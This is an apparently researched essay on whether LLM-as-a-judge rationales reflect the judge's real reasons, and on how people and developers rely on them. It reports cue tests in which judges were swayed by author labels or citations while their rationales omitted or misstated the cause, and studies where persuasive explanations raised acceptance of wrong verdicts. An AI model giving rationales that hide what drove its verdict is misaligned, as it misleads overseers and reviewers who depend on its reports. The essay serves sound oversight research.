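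A long piece of reasoning may contain the real reasons among many steps that made no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can pick out the steps that mattered. Their measure of a step's importance is

A = Q − V

where V is the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer just before the step, and Q is the chance just after it. To estimate these chances, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer.

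In one geometry problem, the model wondered in two similarly worded steps whether it had made an error. The first step left the chance unchanged, while the second led the model to a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for a small model without built-in thinking.

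The readers in this experiment were other language models, which saw the text and rated each step. Guessing would score about 0.02, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect reader to roughly 0.6. The best untrained reader scored about a ninth of that limit. Readers trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 when the final answer was wrong, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it was right.

People might do better than these readers, and the problems were in mathematics rather than judging. The measure also gives a score of zero to a step that the answer logically requires if the model would almost always have written it anyway. A reader who picks such a step has understood the argument, but Du and colleagues count the choice as a miss. Their result concerns which steps changed the outcome, and a faithful account of the reasoning would have to identify those steps.

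In a cue test that comes closer to judging, a small Qwen3 model with built-in thinking decided whether the people who wrote 100 personal stories were in the wrong. It answered that they were not 37% of the time without a cue and 95% of the time with a cue suggesting that answer. The share of its responses with at least one step that changed the outcome fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In most cases, the cue had apparently settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned the cue could have no further effect.

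### Face validity and claims that a reader can check

In measurement theory, a measure has face validity if its results look plausible. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the studies they reviewed establish little more than face validity for rationales, and that language models are especially hard to validate because their output looks coherent even when it is wrong. The cue tests support this criticism, since nothing in the rationales for the labelled stories would have made a reader suspect that the labels had influenced the judge.

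Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a model can give a plausible explanation of a human choice without having found its cause. To show that the model has found the cause, researchers need a test that an explanation made up from the outcome alone could not pass. By that standard, asking readers whether a judge's rationale seems reasonable is a weak test, because a rationale invented after the verdict could pass it.

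A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't state the judge's real reasons. If a judge writes that a function fails on an empty list, a programmer can test that claim whether or not the bug was the judge's real reason. Wang accepts a version of this argument, since a plausible account may still suggest hypotheses worth testing. *Judging the Justification* (2026) applies the same idea to training. It grades a judge's rationale by whether the reasons are valid and well supported, rather than by whether they match a reference explanation, and reports better results than strong existing judges.

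How much a reader can learn by checking a rationale depends on the verdict. A bug or a broken length limit can settle a comparison, so a reader who confirms it has confirmed most of the verdict. In most comparisons of advice or style, both responses have merits. A judge swayed by an author label can then defend either choice with true statements, and checking them won't reveal what the judge left out. Whether readers do check rationales or are simply persuaded by them is a separate question for experiments with people.

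When a judge must weigh several merits, a developer may learn more from many verdicts than from any single rationale. *JudgeProfile* (2026) finds the weights on 87 attributes of the outputs, such as correctness, empathy and wordiness, that best predict a judge's choices. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. These weights describe a judge's general habits and can't explain a particular verdict. They also rest on correlations, so a cue test would still have to confirm that changing an attribute changes the choice.

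## What rationales give people who build and tune judges

A rationale can help a developer build a judge by suggesting that the judge has misunderstood a criterion, which she can then test. She usually starts by writing a criterion, noting the verdicts she expects on a few outputs, and running the judge on them. Where its verdicts differ from hers, she reads the rationales to find out whether the judge misread the criterion, misread the output or found something she had missed. She then rewrites the criterion and runs the judge again, repeating this until she is satisfied before running it on the full set of outputs.

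EvaluLLM, an early IBM tool for this work, showed a rationale beside each comparison so that users could decide whether to trust the result or change the settings. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight experts as they used the tool to find the best model for writing news headlines. The experts wanted several rounds of revision. One said it is hard to express criteria in a way that makes sense to the model, and also "hard in your own mind to figure out" what makes a good headline. Another struggled because he had to write his criteria before seeing any headlines.

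The interviews show why developers need a loop but didn't test whether rationales improve it. The experts also asked for information rationales don't normally contain, such as the exact prompt sent to the judge and whether the tool swapped the order of the outputs.

### From a rationale to a better criterion

In the study of EvalAssist, the tool that followed EvaluLLM, one task was judging whether emails about an office Christmas party were inclusive. One criterion said that an email should mention different cultures and holidays, such as Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, and not be exclusive to one culture. A participant then added that the email should use inclusive terms such as "holiday" and "festive".

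A rationale could prompt this change in the following way. Suppose the judge passes an email that names all four holidays but is titled "Christmas party", and the developer expected it to fail. She can't tell from the verdict alone what went wrong. If the rationale cites the four holidays in the email's favor and doesn't mention the title, she may suspect that her criterion covers holidays but not vocabulary. She adds the sentence about terms and runs the judge again. If the verdict changes, her evidence that the wording mattered is that change, not the rationale, which only gave her the idea.

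A rationale can also show that people interpret the same word differently. Some participants thought an inclusive email should mention every culture, while others thought it should mention none, so an email that names four holidays would pass for the first group but not the second. Another participant checked whether the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives an example in which a response met the criterion only if it did not ask the user for more information. In a test case that Han and Kim wrote, the user's message already contained everything needed, but the response asked for it again. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the response asked follow-up questions and should fail. But it marked the criterion as met, and added that this meant the response failed. It had apparently taken "met" to mean that the response did what the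 criterion forbids. GPT-6 Luna made the same error but gave only a score, so Han and Kim couldn't tell whether the cause was the same.

One repair the rationale suggests is to ask the judge whether the response requests more information and have the program reverse the answer. The diagnosis still needs to be tested by trying this repair. Han and Kim describe the explanation as coming before the verdict, but in the reply they print, the verdict comes first, so the explanation may only justify a verdict the judge had already given.

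### What the EvalAssist study measured

Ashktorab and colleagues recruited 15 practitioners at IBM, who each completed six tasks. Participants judged inclusive emails, news summaries and answers from a personnel chatbot, scoring single outputs in one task of each kind and comparing outputs in the other. They could revise their criteria until they were satisfied.

Participants ran 131 evaluations in total, or about 1.5 per task. On average, they ran 0.72 more per task when scoring single outputs than when comparing them, which implies about 1.8 evaluations per scoring task and 1.1 per comparison task. Most participants therefore probably ran only one evaluation in each comparison task.

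Participants also found the rationales more helpful for scoring single outputs than for comparing them, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.008). The layout may explain the whole difference. In the scoring tasks, each rationale appeared beside its verdict. In the comparison tasks, participants had to click on a result to open a pop-up and then read a separate rationale for each pair, or six rationales for four summaries. They reported that they often didn't notice these rationales.

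Participants' comments were mixed. One wrote, "I didn't trust fully in the beginning, but the explanations helped." Another said that the explanations "helped me see the shortcoming of AI", but that they could not fix it even after rewriting the criteria several times.

In Ashktorab and colleagues' study of 15 people, trust did not differ significantly between scoring and comparing. They find this encouraging, but such a small study could easily miss a real difference. More importantly, every participant had rationales in both conditions, so the study can't show whether rationales raise trust. Participants also reported their own trust and worked for the company that made the tool.

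The tool displayed a warning about position bias in 35% of evaluations, and participants found the tool more helpful when it did. One said the warning had inspired them to simplify and rephrase the criteria. A consistency check can therefore prompt people to revise their criteria, as a rationale can, without explaining the judge's reasons.

A randomised experiment tested the effect of giving students general information about a judge, similar to what the EvaluLLM experts had wanted. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 grade students' plain-English explanations of computer code. All the students received the same kind of written feedback, but only the 81 in the treatment group, and not the 74 in the control group, also learned how the grader worked and how accurate it had been on each question.

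On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the accuracy of the grading at 0.90 and the others at 0.59 (p = 0.027). The informed students were no more willing to have the grader mark their exams (0.78 and 0.84). The accuracy result is weak because it was the only significant one among nine survey questions and would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had also told the informed students that the grader was about as accurate as a person, so their ratings may partly repeat that claim. Since both groups had written feedback, the experiment did not measure the effect of rationales.

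### When the practitioner changes instead of the judge

Developers often use agreement with the judge to decide when a criterion is good enough. But in the EvalAssist study, some participants changed their expected results partway through to match the judge's verdicts, especially after reading the explanations. Ashktorab and colleagues write in their talk slides that the explanations and the bias warning either prompted people to revise their criteria or "convinced them to adjust their expectations", and that this improved agreement.

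Only one of those two routes to agreement can improve the judge. Suppose a developer and her judge agree on 6 of 10 outputs. She could raise agreement to 9 of 10 by rewriting the criterion so that the judge corrects three verdicts, or by changing three of her own expected results. The second change would leave the judge no better than before.

She may still be right to change her mind. One participant said that the judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric" and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. But the study had no independent set of right answers, so it can't show how often participants learned from the judge and how often they accepted its mistakes. A developer can guard against those mistakes by keeping her original expected results and testing the final criterion on new outputs labelled by someone who hasn't read the rationales.

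Checking criteria against new outputs also guards against ones that fit only the examples at hand. When participants scored single outputs, their most common revision, at 37% of changes, was to make a definition more specific. One criterion for summaries was whether they gave the price and date of a dress worn by Vivien Leigh. It might produce perfect agreement on summaries of the article that mentioned the dress, but it would be useless for any other article.

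### Finding faults and fixing them

The form of a rationale affects how many faults people find in a judge's evaluations. In *Evalet*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had ten people review a judge's evaluations of horror stories and advertisements. In one version of their tool, the judge gave each text a score and a general justification. In the other, it rated individual fragments of the text, with a short rationale for each. In 15 minutes, participants found an average of 3.40 problems with the evaluations when they had the fragments and 2.30 when they had the general justifications (p = 0.04). Participants decided what counted as a problem, so some of these may have been sound verdicts that they disliked.

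In the version with general justifications, one participant didn't read the judge's summaries or justifications at all because they didn't trust them. Another moved on whenever an output scored 100% and the one-line summary "seems to make sense". A reader who works this way will miss any wrong verdict that comes with a plausible summary. Fragments can also omit relevant text. In a separate test on texts with known errors, the judge picked out about 90% of the relevant sentences, and someone who reads only the fragments would not see the rest.

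Kim and colleagues then asked participants to correct two known faults in the judge. For advertisements, the corrections worked on 77.0% of test cases with fragments and 72.7% with general justifications. For horror stories, they worked on 24.9% and 37.7%, respectively. Each group had only five people, so these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that a format that helps people find faults also helps people fix them. Correcting the judge was difficult partly because participants had to add whole fragments as examples, sometimes several sentences long, when only a short phrase was relevant.

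Better wording may not fix some faults. The 2026 paper *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* describes two errors that need different fixes. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewarded output in English because that matched the user's prompt, although the criterion required Chinese. A firmer instruction might correct that. GPT-5.4 had to check that a programmer had combined similar software tests, but it passed code that combined only some of them. It seems to have interpreted the criterion correctly but not checked the whole output, so rewriting the criterion is less likely to help.

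In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a judge follows its criteria by reversing their meaning. They used 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% of verdicts flipped for answers written by Gemma, and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but some may not have been true opposites, since a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them. The result still fits the complaint of the EvalAssist participant whose rewrites did not fix the judge.

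In Han and Kim's main experiment, five language-model judges applied a set of criteria and explained their verdicts. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using their rationales and the disputed examples. On SummEval, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Their agreement with human experts (Kendall's tau) did not detectably change, at 0.501 before and 0.494 after. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely changed agreement among the judges but gave a slightly higher tau, 0.516. On two other benchmarks, the procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

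Han and Kim's explanation is that the procedure has no information about how the human raters read a clause. The rationales can show that some judges take "inclusive" to mean naming every culture and others take it to mean naming none, but not which meaning the developer wants. A person in the loop can supply that information, as long as she doesn't adopt the judge's reading because it is well argued.

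### Using rationales as clues to a cause

A developer who notices a pattern across many rationales can't conclude from that alone that the judge is biased. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) show why in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They took pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles, citation markers and similar features to one answer in each pair, so the judges should have called every pair a tie. The table gives results for one set of 200 pairs, built from general-knowledge questions.

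| Judge | Picked the answer with citations | Rationales mentioning sources or citations when it won | Rationales mentioning them in ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 100% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2% | 100% | 15.6% |

Rationales rarely mentioned the author labels in the earlier cue tests, but they mentioned citations every time the answer with citations won, perhaps because citations seem like a good reason to prefer an answer. However, GPT-5.5 mentioned citations almost as often when it called a tie. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the rationales only as supporting evidence, not as proof that citations caused the verdicts.

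They tested for cause by adding features to one answer in each pair while keeping the content the same, so only those features could explain a consistent preference. They then added features separately. GPT-5.5 still preferred the altered answer 58.8% of the time when they added only source titles, but never when they added only length, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers.

A developer would naturally respond by telling the judge to ignore citations. Strict instructions turned almost all of these pairs into ties, but they also made some judges miss real differences. In another set of pairs, both answers were correct, but the support for the one with citations was missing a necessary step or gave a weakened version of it. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better answer every time. It did so 71.5% of the time when the prompt told it to put correctness first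 and not to reward citations, and 11.0% of the time with the strictest prompt. The strictest prompt told the judge to call a tie when correct answers differed only in such details, so the 11.0% partly reflects the judge following this instruction. The 71.5% is more worrying, because that prompt still allowed the judge to prefer the better-supported answer. After fixing a bias found in the rationales, a developer therefore needs to test the judge on pairs that really differ in quality as well as on pairs that should tie.

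## Whether reviewers accept wrong verdicts that come with a rationale

A reviewer can only accept or overrule each of a judge's verdicts, whereas a developer who distrusts the judge can rewrite its criteria and run it again. The reviewer may accept a wrong verdict because she assumes the judge is more accurate than she is, or because its rationale persuaded her. Hiding the rationale would prevent only the mistakes that the rationale caused.

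An experiment with three conditions can separate the effect of the verdict from that of the rationale. Let a₀ be the share of cases in which unaided reviewers reach the same decision as the judge, a₁ the share when they see its verdict, and a₂ the share when they see both the verdict and the rationale. The effect of the verdict is a₁ − a₀, and the added effect of the rationale is a₂ − a₁. A study without the verdict-only condition measures only the sum of the two effects, so a rationale can look persuasive when reviewers were deferring to the verdict.

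### Screening health innovations with GPT-4

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment with all three conditions, run in spring 2024 at MIT Solve, a programme that funds startups working on social problems. MIT Solve's staff normally screen out about half of the applications before outside judges read the rest. The researchers drew 48 applications at random from the 531 in a health equity challenge and recruited 228 reviewers. Seventy-two were experts, who were MIT Solve staff, outside reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were community screeners, including 113 business undergraduates.

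An application had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners consider three objective: whether the product has at least reached the prototype stage, addresses the challenge question, and relies on technology. They consider the other two subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 assessed each criterion in a separate prompt that included examples of past decisions. It wrote out its reasoning, summarised it in a short explanation, and then gave a probability that the application met the criterion. The researchers counted a probability below 75% as a failure. They chose this threshold, which they call somewhat arbitrary, to match MIT Solve's aim of rejecting more than half of the applications. GPT-4 recommended 20 of the 48.

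Each reviewer worked in two of the three conditions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application. In every condition, reviewers saw the full application and could open an AI-written summary of it. Unaided reviewers had only these materials. Reviewers in the verdict-only condition also saw whether GPT-4 had passed or failed the application on each criterion, and those in the rationale condition saw both the verdicts and GPT-4's reasons for them.

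The table shows how often reviewers made the decision that GPT-4 recommended. The figures for the two kinds of rejection come from adding the estimated effects to the unaided rate.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Unaided | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
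| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Showing reviewers GPT-4's verdict raised their overall agreement with it by 19 points, and adding the rationale raised it by only 2 more, so reviewers in this experiment deferred mostly to the verdict.

The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on subjective grounds. The verdict alone raised agreement with these rejections by 20 points, and the rationale raised it by another 12 (p = 0.006). When GPT-4 rejected an application on objective grounds, agreement was 3 points lower with the rationale, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.689).

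This may be because reviewers can check an objective verdict themselves, for example by looking for the missing prototype, but nothing in the application settles whether it deserves an outside reviewer's time.

The researchers found no difference between experts and students in how they responded to subjective rejections.

Reviewers passed 68% of applications unaided, 62% with the verdict alone and 57% with the verdict and rationale. Lane and colleagues conclude that the rationale made people stricter overall, but the test they cite compares all three conditions at once, so the unaided reviewers' leniency could have produced the result. The finding on subjective rejections is better supported because it compares the two AI conditions directly. But it is based on a small set of rationales, since GPT-4 rejected only 28 applications, some on objective grounds.

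The researchers also recorded most reviewers' mouse clicks to gauge how closely they examined each application. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for an objective rejection, reviewers who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, compared with the pattern among unaided reviewers. When GPT-4 rejected an application on subjective grounds without giving reasons, reviewers who clicked more were more likely to accept the rejection. Lane and colleagues suggest that reviewers who saw a subjective verdict without a rationale searched the application for flaws, while those given a rationale didn't need to. The click data can't establish this, because the researchers did not control how much anyone clicked. Reviewers who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their own view.

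### Which verdicts were wrong

The agreement figures don't measure over-trust, because GPT-4 may have been right to reject applications that unaided reviewers would have passed. MIT Solve wanted strict screening, and several reviewers' comments suggested that people tend to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. The researchers therefore needed an outside standard to judge which rejections were right, and their account of the results changed as they applied one.

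*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), the first published version, emphasised that rationales significantly affected subjective assessments at every level of expertise, and recommended that people develop skill in working with AI. The 2025 draft, the source of the figures above, includes a supplementary analysis based on external judges' quality ratings. In that analysis, reviewers who saw only the verdict selected better applications than both unaided reviewers and those who also saw the rationale.

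Later that year, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reported again on the experiment's 3,002 decisions. This time both groups with AI help did better than the unaided group, but adding the rationale still brought no improvement over the verdict alone. The researchers found that reviewers followed GPT-4 more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and concluded that reviewers used coherence as a shortcut for judging quality. They also reported some evidence that rationales may lead reviewers to reject unconventional applications with high potential.

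In August and September 2026, press reports described new research from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which AI explanations led people to worse decisions. The reports cover a new analysis of the same experiment's 2024 data, so they don't count as a replication. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes 228 evaluators who screened MIT Solve applications under the same three conditions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, gives the same 54% agreement for unaided reviewers. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, cite the 2026 version with the same main title and eight authors as the 2025 draft. Wright calls the reviewers experienced, but about two-thirds were community screeners, most of them undergraduates.

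The new analysis classifies each decision as right or wrong. According to Okoone, the standard was a panel of four human experts. Wright quotes the researchers' conclusion that verdicts alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". Reviewers given rationales were especially likely to follow GPT-4's rejections, including those of applications the panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a reviewer checks a wrong verdict and corrects it.

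The versions differ on whether reviewers with rationales did better than unaided ones, perhaps because the measure of quality changed. Each version reports that adding the rationale did not improve decisions over the verdict alone.

An invented example shows how rationales can make people follow a judge more often without improving their decisions. GPT-4 rejects 100 applications on subjective grounds, and the expert panel would have rejected 50 of them. Reviewers accept 44% of the rejections without rationales and 56% with them, the same rates as in the experiment. The example assumes that they accept right and wrong rejections equally often. With rationales, they therefore accept 6 more right rejections and 6 more wrong ones. Over-trust rises from 44% to 56%, but reviewers still make 50 correct decisions.

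More generally, suppose that a share q of the verdicts is right and that rationales raise acceptance by d for right and wrong verdicts alike. The share of correct decisions then changes by

d(2q − 1)

With d at 0.12, rationales would raise accuracy by 4.8 percentage points if 70% of the verdicts were right and lower it by 4.8 if only 30% were. The 2026 analysis found no gain, which suggests that the verdicts people accepted only because of the rationale were wrong about as often as they were right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, an experiment published in May 2026, similarly found somewhat higher reliance and no substantial change in accuracy.

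Okoone reports that rationales also led reviewers to advance fewer applications that the panel would have rejected, but to reject substantially more that it would have advanced. For a funder looking for a few exceptional ideas, a wrong rejection may be worse than spending an hour on a poor application. In fraud detection or quality control, where the researchers think rationales might be useful, more caution may be worth the extra false alarms.

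Reviewers also went along with GPT-4 when it approved applications that the experts considered poor, according to a Computerworld report reposted in APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*. The agreement figures are consistent with this, but the rationale doesn't seem to be responsible, because agreement with GPT-4's approvals rose from 78% to 88% whether or not reviewers saw its reasons.

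De Freitas and colleagues cite this experiment among their sources and recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. The evidence supports that advice for quick judgments of quality by a strict judge. It is weaker for objective criteria, where the rationale had no detectable effect on agreement. The panel was also only forecasting which early-stage projects deserve support, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been sensible.

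### Suggested labels without rationales

If people defer mostly to the verdict, they should follow a model's suggestions even when it gives no reasons. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers labelled quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

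Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels proposed by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form. None of these conditions included a rationale, so the experiment measures how a verdict alone influences workers' labels on a subjective task and can't show what a rationale would add.

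Workers followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. They rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful (1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2). Ratings did not differ notably between the three presentations, so knowing that a suggestion came from AI did not make people think less of it.

The suggestions did not save time. On the New York quotes, workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the increase. In most of the comparisons, workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task.

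Schroeder and colleagues also included test questions to check that workers understood the task. The failure rate was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between conditions, which the researchers treat as some assurance that workers did not severely over-rely on the model. This is limited assurance because they chose test questions on which nearly everyone agreed. A worker could answer all of these correctly and still adopt the model's label whenever a quote was ambiguous.

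Most of the quotes had no independent right answer, and people working alone showed only low or moderate agreement with each other, so a shift towards the model's labels is not necessarily over-trust. The shift causes a different problem when the labels are used as the standard for testing a model. Schroeder and colleagues found that the models scored significantly higher against labels that people had produced with suggestions than against labels people had produced alone.

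The MIT Solve figures show how large this inflation could be. GPT-4 would appear to be right 54% of the time when compared with unaided reviewers, but 73% of the time when compared with reviewers who had seen its verdicts, even though its recommendations were the same. People who label outputs for testing a judge should therefore see neither its rationales nor its verdicts.

### Checking answers that come with arguments

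The MIT Solve reviewers had less than three minutes for each application. More time and access to other sources might help people catch a model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) as a problem of scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their participants checked a model's answers to questions with two options, a task much like reviewing a judge's choice between two outputs.

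Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's transcripts for MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and found that accuracy was lower in longer conversations. People sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

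A simpler strategy could explain why people succeeded. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, getting about 70 right. A model gets 75 right, with its errors spread evenly across the questions. If she answers the 40 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, she gets 40 + 45 = 85 right without evaluating any arguments. Once the model also knows everything she knows, this strategy does no better than accepting all of its answers. The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, since harder questions could cause both longer conversations and more mistakes.

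In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it freely were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Those who also saw the model argue for both options reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. Every participant could ask the model for its reasons, so the experiment had no verdict-only condition.

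For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who answered 48 questions in the same four subjects over several weeks. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then read a long answer by GPT-4, researched the question online and estimated again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its argument.

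The guidance did not help overall. The researchers planned for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 4 correct answers out of 48, so they could have missed a smaller one. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. A person who has read a plausible legal argument may search for the doctrine it cites, find that the doctrine exists, and take this as support for the argument without asking whether the doctrine applies to the case. Letting people check a model's claims is therefore not enough to prevent over-trust, at least when they lack expertise in the subject.

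The experiment can't show how much of the added confidence came from GPT-4's reasoning, because both groups read its full argument. A third group that saw only its choice of A or B and then did the same research would have separated the effect of the argument from the effect of knowing the choice. Some of the increase may also be reasonable, since people have grounds to move towards the answer of a model that is usually right, even before reading its argument.

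## What experiments on explained AI answers add

Few experiments compare people's decisions with and without a judge's rationale. Many more study how people decide whether to accept an answer that a model has explained. These people are in much the same position as someone reviewing a judge's verdict, because both see a conclusion and an argument for it from a model that is sometimes wrong, and both can overrule the conclusion.

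Some differences limit the comparison. A reviewer can usually check a judge's rationale against the texts in front of her, for example to see whether a summary really leaves out a date, whereas an explanation of a factual answer often rests on facts that aren't on the page. The answers in most of these experiments are plainly right or wrong, but many verdicts on advice or style are not. Most of the researchers also picked questions so that the system was wrong 40% or 50% of the time. Good judges are wrong less often than that on many tests, and people may read explanations less carefully when a system is mostly reliable.

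### Explanations that raised acceptance of wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the participants had answered any given question correctly. In the main experiment, each person saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, four of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, links to three sources, both, or neither.

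| What came with the answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each question had only two options, so anyone who answered wrongly when Theta was wrong had accepted Theta's answer. By this measure, explanations raised over-trust from 78.2% to 82.8%. They also raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points, so average accuracy over all the questions rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. That gain may be due to chance, because the study reports no significant difference between the two increases in acceptance. Explanations made people more confident whether Theta was right or wrong, and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

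Sources alone lowered over-trust to 68.2%, but adding an explanation raised it again, to 76.9%. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which deployed systems can't guarantee. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

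Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One accompanied the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent, so even with a contradiction, about 70% accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the model's text and didn't plant them, so the three questions may also have been easier than the other nine.

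Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. The participants saw mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of these problems correctly. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different display.

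| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The third column is over-trust. The last column is what Palod and colleagues call false trust. If the system is right with probability q, and people accept a share r of its right answers and w of its wrong ones, then

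false trust = (1 − q)w / ((1 − q)w + qr)

Over-trust and false trust can move in opposite directions. The one-sided explanation increased over-trust but reduced false trust, because it raised w a little and r a lot.

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in its table the answer-only group had the highest rate of false trust. The paper attributes this to that group's limited knowledge, although all five groups came from the same population. It also reports no significance tests, and each over-trust figure rests on about 100 judgments, so a gap of four points is weak evidence. The data best support the modest finding that people shown an argument for the answer accepted more answers, both correct and incorrect, and that those shown both sides had the lowest over-trust.

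After each problem, participants also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full reasoning traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations after R1 answered, so they could not have been a record of R1's reasoning. Readers' sense that they understand the AI's reasoning is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful, and also to whether the answer is correct. With full traces, participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged answers correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

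### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

Readers might still be protected if they notice bad reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people. Each person saw one picture, a description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. In some versions, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

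People reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail and 39.4% with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases with sound reasoning. Those who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who spotted one rated it at 1.99. The detection rates probably overstate how often readers would normally catch errors, because the question prompted people to look for them.

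Missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six current models. This resembles the typical fault in the cue tests, where judges' rationales seldom mentioned the label that had swayed the verdict. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice an omission she has to think of the missing point herself.

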